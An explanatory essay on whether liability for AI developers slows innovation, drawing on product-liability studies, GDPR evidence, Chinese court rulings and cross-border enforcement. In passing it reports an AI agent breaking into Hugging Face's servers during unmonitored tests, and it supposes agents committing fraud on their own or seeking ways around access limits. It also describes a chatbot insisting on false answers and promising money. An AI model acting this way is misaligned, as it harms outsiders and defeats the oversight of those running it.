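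The jury in *Benavides* made Tesla pay without any new law on driver-assistance systems, so Marcus overstates his case when he writes that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. Regulation can make lawsuits more effective, though. A reporting rule would let victims find out whom to sue, and proof that a developer broke a safety rule would help them show negligence. Lawsuits can in turn expose dangers that a regulator missed.

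Companies that accept regulation may ask for immunity in return, arguing that they did everything the government required. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. If Congress made it a complete defence, companies that followed the rules would be exempt from liability for any harm the rules did not cover.

By late 2026 the administration was no longer relying on lawsuits alone. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It has since given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In Congress, the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills Hashim and colleagues describe, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block a dangerous model. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions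 their models take against outsiders, including intrusions like the one in July. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

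## Whether liability slows innovation

Some politicians and companies want AI developers to face as few rules and lawsuits as possible because they fear losing a race. Set out in full, the competitiveness argument has four premises:

1. Liability makes it more expensive to build and release AI.
2. Higher costs lead to less innovation, or slower innovation.
3. Rivals elsewhere do not bear these costs, so they gain.
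4. The lead is worth more than the harm that would go uncompensated.

The conclusion that the law should exempt AI, or bind it only lightly, depends on all four premises. For example, if liability led developers to build safer agents without slowing down, rivals would gain little. Other industries provide good evidence about how liability affects costs and innovation, and that evidence is more mixed than either side suggests.

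### Who makes the argument

At the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026, Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said "we've got to continue to be competitive with AI". Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Roll Call reported that President Trump had met AI executives the day before. They signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding", which means nobody could sue over a breach.

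Trump claimed in a December 2025 executive order that excessive state regulation would thwart innovation (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). In March 2026 the White House asked for a federal standard that would replace state laws and be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

Businesses tend to stress the effect on small companies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the costs of state laws fall hardest on small companies because larger firms can absorb them. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, gave a similar reason for vetoing an AI bill in 2025, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

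Most of these complaints are about regulation, such as compulsory audits and impact assessments. But *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, by the start-up lobby group Engine, also objects to liability. It warns that start-ups would face expensive lawsuits over things they cannot control if they were liable for how customers use their tools. That objection is fair when a customer deliberately uses an agent to commit fraud, but not when the agent commits fraud on its own.

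The argument that liability slows innovation is much older than today's AI. In 1990 the Harvard economist Michael Porter wrote that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". European business groups raised a similar objection to the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

### How liability changes what companies build

A developer that may have to pay for harm its agents cause needs money for damages, insurance and lawyers. Legal fees are a large part of that expense. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write that, on average, it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses to get a dollar to the victim of a product accident. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost, especially where market forces and regulation already discourage unsafe products.

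Their reasoning might apply to an accounting agent that makes mistakes in its customers' books, but not to one that breaks into a stranger's servers, since, as Weil points out, only customers can take their business elsewhere.

Lawsuits also distract staff from research and may delay improvements, because claimants can try to use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective (Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, 2024). Courts may also be biased against new products. In one experiment, judges preferred an older product with familiar hazards to a new one with uncertain risks, even when the new one was safer on average.

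Some companies respond to liability by abandoning a product. Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, gives the example of contraceptives. He cites a 1990 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that American work on new ones lagged Europe's by ten years and put part of the blame on liability costs.

But liability also gives companies a reason to invent safer products. Suppose an agent does $8 million of harm a year, and its developer could spend $5 million once to build a version that does only $2 million. If the developer is not liable, it gains nothing from the new version unless customers will pay more for safety. If it is liable for all the harm, it saves $6 million a year and recovers the development cost within the first year.

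Safety can also attract buyers. Galasso and Luo describe earlier research which found that CT scanner makers innovated more after the press reported accidents, particularly in features that limit patients' radiation exposure. Another study found that strict testing of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, made doctors more willing to use them. Companies and their customers can similarly learn from court rulings what counts as safe enough, though often only after years of uncertainty.

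A more careful version of the competitiveness argument is that any useful agent can face the same problem as safety research, because its developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an agent is worth $10 million to its developer and $5 million to other people, and does $12 million of harm. Society would gain $3 million, but a developer liable for all the harm would lose $2 million and cancel the agent.

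An exemption would make this agent profitable to deploy, but it would do the same for an agent that was worth $1 million to its developer and nothing to anyone else, and that did the same $12 million of harm. A subsidy of slightly more than $2 million for the first agent would avoid that problem and leave its victims' claims intact, though a government would have to know which agents deserved a subsidy.

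### Liability costs and research spending

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large statistical study of liability and innovation in 1993. They compared large American firms in the mid-1980s, measuring each firm's liability by its spending on liability insurance. They estimated that, at average liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But at very high levels of liability, the effect became negative.

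The study compared firms at about the same time, so the causation might run the other way. A firm that spends heavily on research sells more unfamiliar products, which may lead to more lawsuits and higher premiums. Looking back in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), Viscusi accepts that "sorting out causality remains difficult". He also takes a gloomier view of the results than many people who cite them. Industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales, which he sees as a sign that courts dislike new technology.

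For AI, the reversal at high levels of liability probably matters more than the average effect. Compensation for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be small for a leading laboratory, but Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses could reach billions of dollars and would be hard to predict. Viscusi argues that very large and uncertain awards are most likely to make firms drop new products instead of improving them.

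### Caps on damages against doctors

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared medical-device patents across American states from 1985 to 2005, before and after some states capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial harm. Patenting was about 14% lower where caps were in force, whereas it should have been higher if liability holds back innovation.

The likely reason is that doctors buy some devices to avoid being sued. If a tool makes a difficult operation slightly safer, a hospital that buys it saves money by preventing injuries. A cap reduces those savings, so the hospital is less willing to pay for the tool, and inventors have less reason to develop it.

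The details fit this explanation. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in fields where they seldom do, such as dentistry. The caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which suggests that the states passing them had not simply become less inventive. Most of the fall came after five years, about the time one might expect it to take to develop a new device.

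The caps did not significantly affect the most valuable fifth of patents, judged by how often later patents cited them. Liability therefore seems to have encouraged mostly useful improvements rather than breakthroughs.

The caps protected the doctors who used the devices, so the study is more relevant to deployers of AI agents than to developers. A bank that must pay when its agent empties the wrong account has a reason to buy a better monitor, and that demand gives inventors a reason to develop one. The study does not show what would happen if developers faced more lawsuits.

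### The suppliers who left the implant market

Liability did hold back innovation in medical implants, and this is probably the best evidence for the competitiveness argument. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain that the chemical company DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, which used about five cents' worth in each joint. When surgeons found that the joints were breaking up, patients sued Vitek, which filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

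Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The suppliers that left gave up almost no revenue, because the implant market was worth about 0.005% of what polymers earned in other industries.

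Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, since silicone breast implants had led to a similar wave of lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. For example, if each group had 100 patents a year before 1990 and patents for other devices then rose to 110, a relative fall of 36% would mean about 70 implant patents a year instead of 110.

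American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymers. This suggests that the loss of suppliers caused the decline, because a general fear of implants should have affected both groups. Innovation fell among the big chemical companies' customers, but not at the chemical companies.

A simplified version of the paper's model shows why. Suppose 100 implant makers would each buy one unit of polymer, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. If the polymer costs nothing to make, the supplier earns the most by charging $50, and 50 makers buy. An expected liability of $40 per unit raises the most profitable price to $70, and only 30 buy. If the expected liability is above $100, no maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves this market even though its other markets are profitable.

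In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the benefit of any injury prevention due to liability.

They name AI as a field where this could happen again, because the harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small companies that might go bankrupt. An AI laboratory might earn $10,000 a year from a start-up whose agent pays invoices, and face $50,000 a year in expected claims over payments the agent makes to fraudsters. The laboratory would probably cut the start-up off or demand proof of insurance, even if the agent was worth far more than $50,000 to the people who used it.

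However, DuPont did not design the jaw joint, whereas a laboratory's training shapes nearly everything an agent does. The 1998 exemption would not have covered a supplier that helped design the implant. A company that rents out computers or supplies ordinary software components is the closest equivalent to DuPont, and there is a good case for protecting it. The case for protecting the laboratory is weaker, particularly when it runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in July.

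### What happens while a company is being sued

Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits directly against manufacturers, following 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major group of lawsuits, the companies being sued became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new products of the same type. Competitors selling that type of product also slowed down, though by less.

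Product releases recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the companies did not file fewer patents, so they seem to have kept inventing but delayed new products. The slowdown did not spread to other types of device, even closely related ones. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that people generally cannot bring state-law claims over devices that have passed the most demanding federal review. Lawsuits over those devices became less common, and Galasso and Luo used this change to confirm that lawsuits reduced the number of new products. It is therefore unlikely that companies were sued simply because they had already run out of ideas.

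The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. A maker of hip replacements could survive a delay that might ruin an AI developer, whose models can become outdated within months. If the effect is confined to one type of product, its reach depends on how broad that type is. A company sued over one kind of hip joint can still sell pacemakers, but a lawsuit over a general-purpose model could affect everything its developer sells.

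But software is easier to change than an implant. A developer can add a confirmation step to an agent in days, while an implant maker may need years of testing and a new approval.

### The 1994 law on small aircraft

Supporters of exemptions often point to small aircraft. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 in 1978 and 928 in 1994. *Remembering GARA* (2024), a retrospective in the aviation magazine AIN, notes that Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, Piper went bankrupt, and most people in the industry blamed product liability.

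Small aircraft last for decades, and a manufacturer could be sued over any it had ever made. FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover* reports an industry estimate that claims and legal defence cost manufacturers $210 million a year in the 1980s. That was $84,000 for each of the about 2,500 aircraft made in 1985. But a manufacturer that stopped making aircraft could still be sued over its old ones, so liability for old aircraft better explains why manufacturers were short of money than why they stopped production.

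The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most product liability claims over small aircraft and their parts once they were 18 years old. By 2000, yearly shipments had tripled to 2,816. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites figures showing that a typical manufacturer faced 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001. According to Warwick, the manufacturers' trade association claimed that research and development investment rose by 150% in the Act's first five years.

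The act probably helped, but nobody can say by how much. Experts consulted for *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, rated the act the most important cause of the recovery. They also credited the strong economy and a new way of sharing ownership of business aircraft. They blamed part of the earlier decline on recessions and a loss of interest in flying. Even after the recovery, manufacturers shipped fewer than a sixth as many aircraft as in 1978. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, so any savings on liability did not make flying cheaper.

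#### Accidents after the exemption

Helland and Tabarrok found that exempt aircraft had fewer accidents. They followed a random sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and examined what changed when each passed the age limit. The manufacturer had made its design decisions 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so any sudden change had to come mainly from pilots and owners. Those who could no longer sue flew less often, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

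This is good evidence that people take more care when nobody will compensate them. It applies to an AI agent's user, who can check the agent's plans before approving them. It applies much less to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which could protect its passwords better but could not supervise OpenAI's tests.

The act also gave manufacturers much less protection than many AI companies want, since they remained liable for every new aircraft for 18 years. A similar limit for AI would do little for developers, because few models are likely to remain in use that long. The recovery is therefore evidence for ending claims over very old products, but it doesn't support exempting new ones.

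### Evidence about regulation

Studies of regulation are a poor guide to the effects of liability, because regulation usually imposes costs on every company, including those that never harm anyone. The strongest recent evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

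*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%.

The number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply as the total, which suggests that the missing apps were not all worthless. Developers cannot easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches also prevents some successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would reduce users' benefit from apps by about 32% in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

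The study's main weakness is that it had no unaffected group for comparison, because the law covered any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was based. If Google had removed many old apps at the same time, for example, the estimated effect of the law might include some of those losses. But a survey of 650 German developers supports the general finding. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

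The GDPR findings are relevant to AI rules that would impose paperwork on thousands of small developers. They are much less relevant to a duty to pay for break-ins, which would cost the developer of a harmless app little beyond insurance.

#### Rules that begin at a certain size

Once French companies have 50 workers, they must follow many additional employment rules, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that companies just below the threshold were unusually unlikely to innovate, and that they responded with less innovation than other companies did when demand for their exports rose. The owner of a company with 49 workers has less reason to invent something if success would mean hiring a fiftieth.

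In a model of the whole economy, the rules reduce innovation by an estimated 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to small improvements. A company with a truly original idea expects to grow well past 50 workers, so the threshold matters less to it.

These were employment rules, and the study does not measure their benefits to workers. For AI, the study is useful for designing thresholds. California's AI safety law for frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026, places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up is unlikely to abandon an important invention to stay below that figure, but it might if the threshold were $5 million.

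#### Evidence that regulation helps

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the idea that safety and innovation are opposed. It cites a review of 58 studies as showing that environmental rules consistently encourage innovation. It also cites research on firms that Britain's financial regulator selected to test new products under supervision. The research found that these firms' funding rose by 15% and that they were 50% more likely to raise capital.

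The word "consistently" overstates the evidence. Galasso and Luo mention a well-known study in which environmental rules increased research spending but not necessarily patents. Some of the extra spending may have gone on compliance, and the same doubt applies to Viscusi and Moore's results on liability. The British scheme shows that supervision can reassure investors, but we can learn little from it about firms that the regulator did not accept. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also offers what it calls early data on AI-specific regulation, but the survey it cites covered investors' views on digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

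### AI laws and AI developers

AI laws are mostly too new for studies like these. California's safety law and section 1714.46 have been in force for less than a year. *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (Levine, 2025), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that state and local AI rules carry large hidden costs, but bases this on existing research into regulation and innovation. The App Association, a trade group, warns that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. It concedes in the same statement, quoted by S&P Global, that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

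*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which a laboratory supplies an AI system to companies that build products on it, and all of them can invest in safety. In this model, a minimum safety standard for the finished products never reduces anyone's safety investment, and it has no effect if it is below the level companies would choose anyway. The standard can raise or lower profits.

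Requiring the laboratory itself to meet a standard may not make the finished products safer, because the companies treat its safety work as a substitute for their own. If they want a total safety level of 10 and the laboratory provides 6, they add 4. If an auditor makes the laboratory provide 8, they add only 2. The standard raises the total only if it pushes the laboratory above 10, and a standard that is much too strict could drive the laboratory out of the market, as lawsuits drove DuPont out of implants.

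This result is theoretical, and it assumes that either party's safety work can replace the other's, which is doubtful for agents. A bank can limit which accounts an agent can reach, but it cannot retrain the model to stop looking for ways around the limit.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which also uses a theoretical model, cites earlier work in which well-meant rules backfired. For example, requiring companies to explain their AI systems can leave both the companies and their customers worse off. Such results are a reason for lawmakers to be careful about which safety measures they require. They are less of an objection to liability, which lets developers choose their own safety measures.

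OpenAI's experience suggests that accidents can slow a developer more than lawsuits do. The company kept developing more capable models through almost a year of legal claims over ChatGPT, but the Hugging Face intrusion led it to pause some of its training before LASST or California had sued.

Fear of lawsuits may have influenced that decision. But OpenAI might have avoided much of the delay if the prospect of paying damages for a break-in had persuaded it to run its monitors during the tests, and if staff had acted on an alarm.

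## Whether rivals gain, and whether the lead is worth it

Liability that slows American developers helps their rivals only if those rivals face less of it. American politicians who make the competitiveness argument mostly have China in mind, so their argument depends on Chinese law being less strict with developers.

### The law Chinese developers face

China has no general AI law, but it regulates chatbots more closely than the United States does. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public to keep illegal content out of its answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The rules do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. They probably would not apply to a Chinese laboratory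 that ran a test like OpenAI's, though China's laws against hacking still would.

Chinese developers have less to fear from lawsuits. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the provider not liable in the country's first case about a chatbot's invented answers. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A Mr Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and kept insisting that it was right. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

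The court held that the promise was not binding because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment of its own, the chatbot was not the company's agent or messenger, and Liang could not reasonably have relied on what it said. The court also classified generative AI as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. One of its reasons was that strict liability would overburden providers and hinder innovation, so at least one Chinese court has accepted a version of the competitiveness argument. The court found that the company had taken enough care by warning users about errors, using the industry's normal methods to improve accuracy, and completing its government registration. The law firm Gowling WLG describes Chinese courts' approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy".

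The ruling may not help the developer of an agent that does serious damage. Liang had suffered no real loss, and the court said it would expect more care from services that deal with health or psychological counselling. The court also reasoned that no company could check every answer to every question, but that is a weak defence when an agent breaks into a server.

Chinese courts hold AI companies liable for copyright infringement, but the sums are small. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* describes a case about AI-generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, in which the claimant asked for 300,000 yuan and got 10,000. In another case, a Hangzhou court held an AI platform liable for about 30,000 yuan, or $4,200, according to Hogan Lovells, although the platform argued that its users had uploaded the models and the training images. Anthropic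 agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle American authors' claims over pirated books. That settlement covered hundreds of thousands of books, but the much smaller sums in China are still a real advantage for developers there.

The advantage may shrink. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of China's economic planning agency said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The agency had said much the same in July, and neither announcement shows whether the law will make it easier to sue. But if Congress exempted American developers to match China, it would copy China's small damages without the government controls that go with them.

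### Liability follows the harm

A developer's home law also matters less than the competitiveness argument suggests, because courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm happened. An EU regulation makes this the general rule for torts. American courts use several methods, but for most injuries they reach the same result. If a Chinese company's agent empties a bank account in Ohio, the victim's claim will probably fall under Ohio law, just as it would if the company were in California. Weil makes the same point about foreign developers that harm people in countries with strong liability laws in *The limits of liability* (2024).

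American liability therefore gives a Chinese developer no advantage in competing for an American customer. Suppose liability costs a developer $10 a year for each customer in the United States and $1 for each customer elsewhere. An American company with 80 million customers at home and 20 million abroad pays $820 million a year. A Chinese company with 20 million customers in the United States and 80 million elsewhere pays $280 million. The Chinese company pays less only because it sells less in the United States, and one more American customer would add $10 to either company's bill.

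An American exemption would change this less than its supporters might expect. If it covered every developer, Chinese companies selling in the United States would benefit too. An exemption for American developers alone would still leave them liable for harm in Germany or Japan.

### Judgments that nobody can collect

A foreign developer may be liable for harm and still not have to pay, because the victim first needs a court with jurisdiction over it. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's machine cut off four of a worker's fingers in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company there, because it had sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting New Jersey in particular. A foreign laboratory that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download could make a similar argument.

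A victim who wins must then collect the money, which Weil says may be difficult if the developer has few assets in the victim's country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is one such treaty, but China has not joined it and the United States has signed without ratifying. Even if both countries joined, it would help little with AI agents, because its main rule for torts covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If an agent in a Shanghai laboratory hacked a company in New York, the company's claim would probably meet neither condition.

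The threat of losing access to the American market can make foreign companies answer lawsuits where treaties do not. In the 2000s thousands of Americans built or repaired homes with Chinese plasterboard that gave off sulphurous gas and corroded the wiring. One manufacturer, Taishan, largely ignored the lawsuits until 2014, when a federal judge in New Orleans held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. In 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. Courts can put the same pressure on a Chinese AI company that wants American customers, though Taishan's victims had to wait ten years for the settlement.

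That pressure does not work on a developer that gives its weights away and has no business in the United States. This exception is the best evidence that some rivals escape the burden, and it covers a large part of Chinese AI. A government spokesman said in July 2026 that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

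Even so, victims can often still sue somebody. If an American bank builds an agent on a Chinese model and the agent pays a fraudster, the customer can sue the bank. The bank might recover part of the cost from the laboratory if the model were American, but would probably bear all of it with a Chinese one. A bank that expects liability, or its insurer, therefore has a reason to prefer a developer it can sue. Victims have nobody they can practically sue when a criminal downloads a foreign model's weights and hides. The AI LEAD Act's requirement that foreign developers appoint a representative would not close this gap, since a laboratory that does not need the American market could ignore it. Exempting American developers would not close it either, and would leave people harmed by American models as badly off as those harmed by foreign ones.

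Weil also warns that AI development may leave a country if its liability law is strict enough. A company that moved would still face claims from people it harms in the country it left, so liability gives it less reason to move than regulation of training or testing would. The risk is greatest with a company that would take its assets with it and stop selling there.

### Europe as a warning

Opponents of AI rules often point to Europe. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit the EU was "late to the race" because of its digital rules.

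Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave this view some support in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and wrote that often only large companies, many of them not European, can afford to comply. But he traced Europe's weakness mainly to an industrial structure that has barely changed. Over two decades, the biggest American spenders on research shifted from cars and medicines to software and then to digital services, while in Europe carmakers stayed on top. Start-ups that outgrow their home country also run into different rules in the next one. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, nearly all to the United States.

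The EU's AI Act cannot explain much of this, because many of its rules do not apply yet. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes the delays. In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. They did not publish the first standard until October 2026. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has delayed the rules without fixing this.

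The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford goes further than Draghi in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She points out that Europe regulated the digital economy lightly before 2010. An EU directive of 2000 protected online platforms much as section 230 does. No European equivalent of Google (founded in 1998) or Facebook (2004) appeared while the rules were loose. Since then, EU regulators have mainly pursued large American companies, which have kept innovating.

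Bradford offers four other explanations:

- **A fragmented market.** The EU has 24 official languages and many national rules. In 2015 only 4% of the digital services that people used in the EU came from another member state.
- **Weak capital markets.** European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, and banks avoid risk more than venture capitalists do.
- **Harsh bankruptcy laws.** Failure costs a European founder more, which discourages people from starting risky companies.
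- **Immigration.** Europe has no single visa scheme that lets skilled foreigners work across the EU, so it attracts fewer of them.

These causes overlap. Draghi suspects that European start-ups raise less money partly because the fragmented market gives them less room to grow. Bradford accepts that regulation sometimes impedes innovation and that each cause's contribution is hard to measure. Her history shows that light regulation was not enough to produce a European Google. It leaves open whether the later rules did harm, and the disappearance of apps after the GDPR suggests that they did some.

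Her emphasis on fragmentation is also awkward for American supporters of state AI laws, because if 27 national rulebooks hold European companies back, 50 state ones could do some of the same damage. But the remedy is a single national liability rule, which could be as strict as any state's.

### Compute, capital and talent

Differences in liability law also do little to explain why the United States leads China. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11% measured by electrical power, which is probably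 higher because Chinese companies use less efficient chips.

In July 2026 China's planning agency said that the country's AI computing capacity had grown to 2.8 times its level a year earlier, as Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports. China's main obstacle has been access to chips, because the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to it since 2022, though the limits have changed several times. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists export controls and infrastructure investment among the factors that determine who can build the most advanced systems.

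The American advantage in talent comes largely from immigration. In a 2022 sample of leading AI researchers by the think tank MacroPolo, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. Yet 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. A visa rule that sent some of the Chinese-educated researchers home would probably help Chinese AI more than a liability verdict against OpenAI would.

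The United States built its lead under a legal system known for jury trials, class actions and punitive damages. The best counterexample is the law professor Anupam Chander's argument, which Bradford cites, that American internet companies flourished partly because the law protected them from liability for what their users posted. Bradford's history weakens this explanation, since Europe had a similar protection from 2000 and still fell behind. Platforms also face an unusual problem because millions of strangers can create liability for them, whereas a developer's agents are its own work.

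### What the lead would have to be worth

The last premise is that keeping the lead is worth more than the harm an exemption would leave uncompensated. Suppose the lead is worth $100 billion to the United States, and AI agents do $2 billion of harm that nobody would pay for under an exemption. Suppose also that liability reduces the chance of keeping the lead by either 1 or 3 percentage points.

| | Liability costs 1 point | Liability costs 3 points |
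|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lead that an exemption saves | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Harm that an exemption leaves with victims | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Balance | −$1 billion | +$1 billion |

The exemption breaks even if liability's effect on the lead is two points, but nobody can measure that effect nearly so precisely. The studies of other industries do not even agree on whether liability slows innovation.

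The table treats a dollar that victims lose as a cost to the country. An economist might object that damages only move that dollar from the developer to the victim, so the comparison should count only the harm that liability prevents, minus the cost of preventing it. If developers who expected to pay damages spent $200 million on precautions and prevented $1.2 billion of the harm, liability would save the country $1 billion, and the exemption would break even at one point instead of two. This makes an exemption easier to justify, but only because the calculation leaves out who ends up poorer.

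Damages of $2 billion also seem unlikely to cost a developer a $100 billion lead. A company that stood to gain most of that $100 billion would pay the damages and carry on. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 500 times the damages. A three-point effect is more plausible if liability causes delay, for example because a court orders a laboratory to stop testing. But accidents cause delay too, and OpenAI paused its own training after July.

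Some people would value the lead at far more than $100 billion. Senator Rick Scott told the September hearing that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", according to Roll Call. If the lead is worth $1 trillion, the exemption in the table breaks even at 0.2 points. That is a serious argument for protecting military work, but American law already protects it with a narrower rule. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. A similar rule could protect a laboratory that built an agent to the Pentagon's specifications, but it would not cover one whose shopping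 agent emptied somebody's bank account.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

The best argument for an exemption is still that a developer who pays for all the harm but keeps only part of the benefit may cancel a useful agent. That part can be very small. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers.

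A developer's small share of the benefit is less of a problem when the rest goes to customers, because they can pay for the harm through a higher price. Suppose an agent is worth $100 to each customer, competition keeps its price at $20, and it does $5 of expected harm to strangers. If every developer is liable, the price rises to $25 and customers still buy the agent.

Liability can deter too much development when some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, such as rivals who copy a new training method. An exemption is a poor way to reward that benefit, because its value to developers is proportional to the harm they do. Suppose two laboratories each publish ideas worth $50 million to others, but one's agents do $40 million of harm and the other's do $1 million. An exemption is worth 40 times as much to the first laboratory, although both have benefited others equally. Research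 grants or prizes could reward them equally. Weil recommends prizes and subsidies for safety research, which also benefits people who do not pay for it.

A government may not know which ideas deserve a grant, but a general tax credit for AI research would avoid that problem without reducing what companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Whether victims should pay for progress

All these calculations add up gains and losses across a whole country. Corrective justice, a theory of tort law that goes back to Aristotle, starts instead from the relationship between two people. If one wrongly harms the other, he must repair the harm, even if third parties benefited. For example, a thief must return a stolen car even if he uses it to drive more people to hospital than its owner did.

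*Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910) extends this idea to someone who made the right choice. During a violent storm, a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, replacing the ropes as they wore out. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The state's supreme court agreed that staying was prudent, since the ship might otherwise have been lost. But it made the ship's owner pay for the damage, because the ship had been saved at the dock owner's expense.

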